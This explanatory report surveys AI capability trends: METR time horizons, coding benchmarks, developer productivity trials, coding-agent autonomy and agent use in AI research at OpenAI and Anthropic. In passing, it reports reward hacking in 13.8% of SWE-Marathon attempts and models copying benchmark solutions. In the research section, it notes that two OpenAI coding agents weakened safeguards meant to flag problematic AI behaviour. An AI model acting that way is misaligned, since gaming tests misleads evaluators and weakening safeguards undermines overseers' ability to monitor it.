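Neither explanation works for 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the horizons are above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. The two suites also give almost the same doubling time, 3.8 and 3.7 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) also reports a marked change that year, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to the post's publication in August. It describes the 2025 pace as perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without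 any very large jumps.

Measurement errors for the strongest models could make the growth in horizons look faster than it is, but probably not by enough to explain the whole speed-up. Opus 4.6 came out almost a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the best horizon had started at 60 minutes and doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 3 hours 24 minutes by then, compared with the 12 hours METR measured.

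METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March note described earlier, puts the largest plausible correction for errors in task lengths at a 60% cut. That would still leave Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of 4 hours 48 minutes, which implies a doubling about every five months. The lower end of the model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies nearly the same doubling time. Opus 4.6 would fall back on the old trend only if several errors had all made growth look faster than it was, such as an unusually low figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with a large overestimate for Opus 4.6.

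Growth probably sped up, and the evidence is stronger for 2025 than for 2024. A doubling time of about four months describes the change better than 89 days, which is partly due to the new tasks and the slow year before.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's main series covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in other fields. Where scores were available for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR fitted the same kind of curve as in its own tests. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if human time was a poor guide to difficulty, that is, if doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

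Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of the curve. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, the average from its own suite, and estimated only the horizon.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person one hour, and a model passes 80% of them. Its odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the assumed slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings above one hour, or a horizon of about five hours. With a slope of 0.41, the value METR's published horizons imply for Opus 4.6, the same score would give more than ten hours. A model that scored 50% a year earlier would have a one-hour horizon under either slope, so the estimated growth rate depends on the slope too. The figures for these benchmarks are therefore less precise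 than those in METR's main series.

METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different absolute levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than the leading field's is 6.6 doublings behind. It would need about two years to reach the leading field's current level if its horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and nearly four years if it doubled every seven months.

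*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, using AI estimates of how long the problems take humans. Its horizons are about 24 minutes for GPT-4, 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and 38 hours for Opus 4.6. These are much longer than METR's, with the Opus 4.6 figure about three times as long. From June 2023 to February 2026, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8), compared with every 4.3 months on METR's revised suite for models since 2023.

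The WeirdML series shows no sign of a speed-up in 2025, though. Its horizons doubled about every four months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, released in September 2024, and about every six and a half months from o1-preview to Opus 4.6. The early figures are very uncertain, since GPT-4's interval runs from four to 51 minutes.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the same contrast using several measures of AI progress. Progress sped up on three of them, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately trained their models and a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up in the same way. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the models tested on it work without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning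 models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so a change of pace is hard to detect. Epoch AI thinks there may have been no comparable speed-up in fields where answers are harder to check.

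## Software engineering

Coding agents now solve most of the single-fault repairs in standard tests and can sometimes rebuild a whole program that would take an engineer weeks. It is less clear how much time they save programmers in practice. A randomised trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers. METR ran a second trial with newer tools, but by then many developers did not want to work without AI, which made the results hard to interpret.

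### SWE-bench Verified

For a long time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test for new coding models. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. In each problem, the agent gets an issue (a description of a fault or missing feature) and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It has to change the code to resolve the issue.

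The agent succeeds only if it passes every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the issue is resolved, so they show whether the agent's change broke anything else. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* adds that Epoch deletes the project's later history so that the agent can't look up the human solution.

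The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

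Most of these flaws were tests that required something the description didn't mention. In one problem, the tests need a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if its function has another name. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the problems, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized which later version of the software introduced a parameter the tests required but the description left out.

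The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the test. If a model could pass them only by knowing the answers, the highest score without that knowledge would be about 84%. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reported that Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard with 95%. Developers had supplied 99 of the leaderboard's 100 scores themselves. A model with that score must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed problems. It may have guessed some of the missing requirements, but a difference between two scores this high is weak evidence of a difference in engineering ability.

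OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Code can also pass the benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many of the passing solutions they reviewed.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including business software. A professional might need hours or days to solve one, and the solution often requires changing several files. Some of the problems are private, to keep them out of training data. The public set has 731 problems in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

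The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 and puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 58.6%. The scaffold affects scores here too. Digital Applied reports a 17.3-percentage-point gap between a developer's own figure and a standardised run.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software flagged suspicious tasks, and then AI agents and human engineers examined them separately. The agent review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

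Some of the broken tasks are too hard to pass, for the same reasons as in SWE-bench Verified. Others are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered such weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69.

An agent that scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro fails 144 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, the agent must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Lax tests could account for 69 of those passes, but a correct solution should have had trouble passing the remaining 36 or more. Copying may explain some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

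But broken tasks make up about a third of the test at most, so they can't explain all of the 57-percentage-point rise in the best score.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. The agent gets written instructions, a time limit and access to a computer through a terminal, where it types commands. It might have to repair a database, design a chip, or produce a mathematical proof or a musical score. A separate program then checks the result on a system the agent cannot reach. Agents may use the internet but are told not to search for solutions to the task.

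This benchmark has also had faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Correcting them for version 2.1 raised some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents compared. This suggests that a test can still show which agent is better even if its scores are wrong.

The Terminal-Bench team replaced most of the easy tasks in version 3.0, which has 74 tasks in seven fields. For version 4.0, the team removed eight of these, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. It also fixed 19 tasks and gave agents eight hours per task so they would rarely run out of time. The table uses the team's results for the older versions and Artificial Analysis's results for version 4.0.

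| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 34.4% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 49.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 59.1% |

Claude Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on version 3.0 than on version 2.1, so a percentage means little without the version number. The harder tasks in version 3.0 also separate the models better, with Fable 5 leading Opus 4.8 by nearly 13 points, compared with five on version 2.1.

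The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a fairer measure of progress, because both ran on version 4.0 under the same conditions. Astra scored 19 points higher. It still failed about four in ten attempts, so version 4.0 can measure further improvement.

### Rebuilding whole programs

A few newer tests use much larger tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents process an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks in June. Agents tried reward hacking in 13.8% of attempts.

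Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode to find out how large a program an agent can write on its own. The agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can test how the original responds to any input, but it has to work out the structure of the new program itself.

Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output is identical to the original's on every test. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them, so it cannot pass by storing the correct answers. The agent has no internet access, and scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program.

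The 25 programs include file utilities, encryption tools and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives gotree as an example, a program of about 16,000 lines that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, that is between 37 cents and about $3 per hour of human work. The model's version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the task doesn't count as solved under Epoch's strict rule.

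On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human help and spent $2,600. Many other coding tests limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, which would have stopped this run very early.

When MirrorCode launched, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models could reliably recreate the small programs, but none could recreate the largest. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run above 99%. Epoch's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and allows up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

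Two weeks of work is far longer than the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. One reason for the gap may be that MirrorCode gives agents an unusually exact specification. An agent that is unsure what its program should do can run the original to find out, but most software projects have no such reference. Epoch also estimated the human times rather than measuring them.

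Memorisation could be another reason, since the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that agents recreated several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation does not account for most of the results, though it may have helped.

### Epoch's software engineering index

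Epoch AI also combines the results of many coding tests into one number, a software engineering version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this version keeps the general index's estimates of how difficult each test is and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. It then recalculates each model's ability using only the model's results on software tests.

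Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly led GPT-6 Astra on this index by 167 to 164. Astra led by seven percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so which model ranks higher at coding depends on the tests used. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, scored higher on the software index than on the general one. The index compares language models with one another, so a three-point lead can't be converted into hours of human work.

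### METR's trial with experienced developers

A programmer who uses an agent still has to explain the job, wait, read the result and correct it, so even an agent that passes a test may not save time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured the overall effect on developers' time.

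METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

1. Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as repairs and new features. They split up any job that would take more than two hours.
2. They predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it.
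3. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that job. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, and submitted it to the project. Another developer usually reviewed it, and they made any changes the reviewer wanted.
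5. They reported how much time they had spent before and after the review.

The jobs were chosen before the coin flip, so only the time they took could vary. Other studies had instead counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code.

The trial's main measure was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

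A negative S means that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues estimated S with a statistical model that also accounted for how long the developers had expected each job to take. Across 246 jobs, S was +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%), so the developers took longer when they could use AI.

Nobody had expected this. The table shows what each group's estimate means for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

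| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| **Measured** | **119 minutes** |

Even after doing the work, the developers thought AI had made them faster. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

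Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five had contributed, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used other AI tools. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

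The developers' knowledge of their projects may also explain why the result looks so different from METR's time horizons. If newcomers needed at least five times as long, as contractors did on METR's own software, a job that takes one of these developers two hours would take a newcomer ten or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, measured in newcomers' time, was only about one hour.

### The follow-up trial

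METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
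| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These numbers suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both of the new intervals include zero. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Developers who expected the most from AI were less willing to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, which would have shown the largest time savings. Some developers also left tasks unfinished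 when the coin flip assigned them to be done without AI, and one completed none of these.

Developers told METR that running several agents at once also made it hard to report the time they spent on each job. Suppose a developer sets one agent to work on a job, turns to a second job while waiting, and finishes both within an hour. If they report an hour for each, the trial records two hours of work when only one has passed. If they try to count only the minutes they spent working on each job, they have to guess.

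METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. That is reasonable, because the people and jobs missing from the data were mostly those with the most to gain, but the data can't show how much larger it was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the new data suggest "material acceleration", a stronger conclusion than the two intervals support.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate the effect of the missing data. The overall speed-up was about 6%, but it ranged from 5% to 25% across developers and jobs. Weighting the results towards those with the largest gains gave about 20%. The reanalysis uses assumptions chosen to favour a large speed-up, and it presents the 20% as an illustration, not a best guess.

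Both trials also count the developer's time but not the reviewer's, so they cannot show whether AI makes more work for the people who check the code. In the second trial, some developers said that the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they could use AI. Some also took on different kinds of tasks because they had agents. When the work changes in these ways, the time saved does not measure the value gained.

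METR plans to try other methods, including shorter and better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same job. Studies of finished work don't depend on people agreeing to take part, but they have no comparison group. In one such study, Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor to OpenAI's public Codex code produced what AI models estimated to be more than 24 hours' worth of work.

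### How long agents work unattended

In ordinary use, coding agents work independently for far shorter stretches than they do in tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked after each instruction before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to about 45 minutes.

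This increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic doesn't attribute it mainly to better models. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or given it larger jobs. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so the length of these stretches may partly reflect who is using the agent.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they stop checking every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

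Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 to examine how users and the agent divide the work. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions for each, such as reading a file or running a command. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

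Over those seven months, repairing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each job would have cost on a freelance market, and the average estimate rose by 27%.

Software professionals had a "verified success" in about 30% of their sessions, and people in other occupations in 26%. A verified success requires firm evidence in the record, such as passing tests or the user saying that the job was done, so many of the other sessions may have gone well too. Success rates differed more by knowledge of the subject, from 15% of sessions for novices to 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. However, a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and users may look more expert when their sessions go smoothly.

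Anthropic is studying its own product, and the June report leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which likely include the longest unattended jobs. *SWE-chat* (2026) is an outside source, a public collection of real sessions with several companies' coding agents. It divides users' objections into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that the result doesn't function. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after the user corrected it, because it never checked its assumption about which setting mattered.

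The collection grew from 205 software projects in April to 707 in September, and its measure of agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents may be only part of the reason, because the mix of agents and projects also changed. Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69% over the same period.

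## AI research inside the companies that build the models

Much of AI research is programming, and the companies that build coding agents now use them heavily for it. Agents write research code, monitor experiments and help researchers with faulty infrastructure, but they do very little of the planning. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March.

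### Which parts of the work agents do

Economists who study automation usually split jobs into tasks. Many use O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs, but its task descriptions are too broad to be much use for studying AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six phases.

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
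| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch calls these ratings "quite subjective". It also notes that its task list describes how people work now, and that AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo summarizing results.

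OpenAI sorted the text its agents had produced by the six phases in its September report. The amount grew in every category between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

Counting text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for a project can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI's researchers also see planning as a weakness of agents. In interviews for the company's November report, they criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said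 Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Agents seem to be especially useful for troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead.

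### How much researchers use agents

Use of agents grew very quickly in the second half of the year. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the research staff's working time. The table's figures come from OpenAI's September report and, for November, from The Rundown AI and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
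|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily use by the median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

At eight running hours each, 5.7 agent-workdays come to about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for every researcher. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

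The dollar figures value this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, not at its own costs. The median dollar figure quadrupled in about two months, while average running time rose by only 84%. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that much of the increase came from more expensive computing per hour. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lists a shift to more expensive models, and changes in the models' behaviour and scaffolds, among the possible causes.

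### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached this goal, though Fortune (2026) notes that the company judged this by its own metrics.

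This is a lower standard than the name might suggest. People still define the task and direct the work, whereas a human intern is usually expected to get better at choosing what to do. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that finished only one three-day task in five could arguably meet it.

OpenAI's goal may once have been more ambitious. A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which is based on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a system that could do tasks of a few days "independently", though that word may come from the summary and not from OpenAI. Working independently doesn't fit the September data, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed an intervention, and those were shorter than the tasks in the definition. OpenAI regards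 the intern as a step towards an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI published its follow-up on November 18. Its main figures cover tasks that agents completed with no intervention at all.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. These figures leave out tasks that agents completed after a correction. If half of the successful longer tasks still needed correction in October, as in the first half of the year, agents would have completed about 70% of all the longer tasks.

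Success rates varied even more between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen describes these as complex inference tasks.

Several differences between these two jobs could explain the gap. An agent that monitors a run reads measurements and looks for signs of trouble. If most runs are healthy most of the time, a report that nothing is wrong will usually be correct. Inference code has to be fast and work with a large existing system, so a program can give the right answers and still be unusable. The coding tasks may also take people longer, but this can't be checked because the published percentages for the two kinds of work aren't broken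 down by human time.

### How the classifier affects the results

OpenAI's success rates depend on an AI classifier's judgement of each outcome and on estimates of how long the tasks would take humans. The September report leaves out every task whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. If researchers delegated 100 tasks and the classifier labelled 40 as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 60%, if they all succeeded.

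The uncertain tasks probably aren't a random sample. Checking whether a repaired script runs is easy, but finding out whether an agent's idea for a new training method was any good can take months. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may therefore remove many of the open-ended tasks, where agents' judgement is weakest. If so, the published rates are more accurate for well-defined work than for research as a whole.

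Changes in what researchers delegate can also raise the overall success rate, even if agents don't improve. For example, if half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would complete 52% of them at the success rates above. If three-quarters were monitoring and the rest inference code, agents would complete about 66%.

A change in the mix of tasks probably explains some of the growth from March to October, since monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably during the year, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. To gain 23 percentage points from this change alone, researchers would have had to switch about 43% of all their tasks from inference code to monitoring in seven months. They may also have learned to pick more suitable tasks within each category or to write better instructions, which this calculation leaves out. But researchers who trust agents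 more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gives the same warning about changing delegation. It also says OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the new figures should not be added to the September charts as one series. The rise from 23% to 46% is reasonable evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but not that the agents' underlying ability doubled.

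### Google and Anthropic

Less evidence is available for Google. Naam's comparison, described in the first section, found far longer time horizons in tests than in internal records at both Google and OpenAI, so a large gap between tests and internal work is apparently not unique to OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI.

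"Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, much like level 4 on Epoch's scale. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time.

Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all research and development work, including work that nobody gave to an agent, while OpenAI's figure is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's index can also exaggerate sudden change, because a slight improvement that moves Claude from doing large parts of a task to doing most of it makes the whole task count. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which makes them less reliable.

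METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why more code and experiments may not bring as much more progress

OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

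An improvement has to pass through many steps before it reaches a finished model. Researchers design it, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and then combine it with other improvements in a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. As agents speed up some steps, the steps they can't do take up more of the researchers' time.

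Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of this limit:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

- **f** is the share of the original working time spent on the steps that agents speed up.
- **s** is how many times faster those steps become.

If agents make half of the work ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the job would only be twice as fast. If the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic no longer took any human time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise its work.

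OpenAI's researchers seem to think agents help them more than this. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, each does about 1.7 times as much. But the question was hypothetical, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

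The median respondent would have given up only 30% of the team's computing power, so researchers may find it harder to do without chips than without colleagues. Experiments need chips as well as code, and agents that write code faster do not increase the supply of chips. OpenAI's computing capacity has also grown a lot since 2025, so agents are not the only cause of the additional experiments.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that OpenAI has no shortage of uses for its chips. If researchers already have ideas for more experiments than their chips can run, agents that prepare still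 more will mostly add to the backlog. Agents could still help by choosing better experiments, but that takes research judgement, which they are said to lack.

People also have to check what agents produce. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. Reviewing every change carefully would catch more such problems but use up some of the time agents save.

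The improvements that agents find may also become less valuable as they use up the easy ones. *Does AI speed up research?*, a blog post, estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. Running the agent a second time does not produce another week's worth. The post argues that even if an agent matches a person's output at first, it can't take over the person's work once the easy improvements run out. This argument depends on how difficult an improvement agents can find, which may have changed since March. The pretraining insights that researchers credit to Codex suggest that it has, though OpenAI's interviews do not show how much those insights improved GPT-6.2 Astra.

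## Mathematics and the natural sciences

AI agents have gone further in mathematics than in any other field of research. Between May and November 2026, they solved a few hundred open problems, some alone and some with mathematicians. In theoretical physics, the best agent gets nearly every well-defined calculation right, but no agent has made a notable breakthrough. In biology, agents can search DNA databases or suggest drugs, but people must test the suggestions in the laboratory.

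### Why mathematics has gone furthest

An agent can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step against fixed rules of logic. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. The agent can therefore find out whether its argument works without waiting for a mathematician to read it.

Some problems are even easier to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them, each with a program that tests proposed answers. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s. For any two rows, multiplying the two entries in each column and adding the products must give zero. A computer can test all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids, far too many to try one by one.

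Reliable checking makes even a low success rate useful. If an agent has a 2% chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find about four correct proofs among the 200. In practice, repeated attempts help less than this because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same task, so it matters that the attempts differ. Checkable answers also make mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning.

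But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. It would accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity or blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

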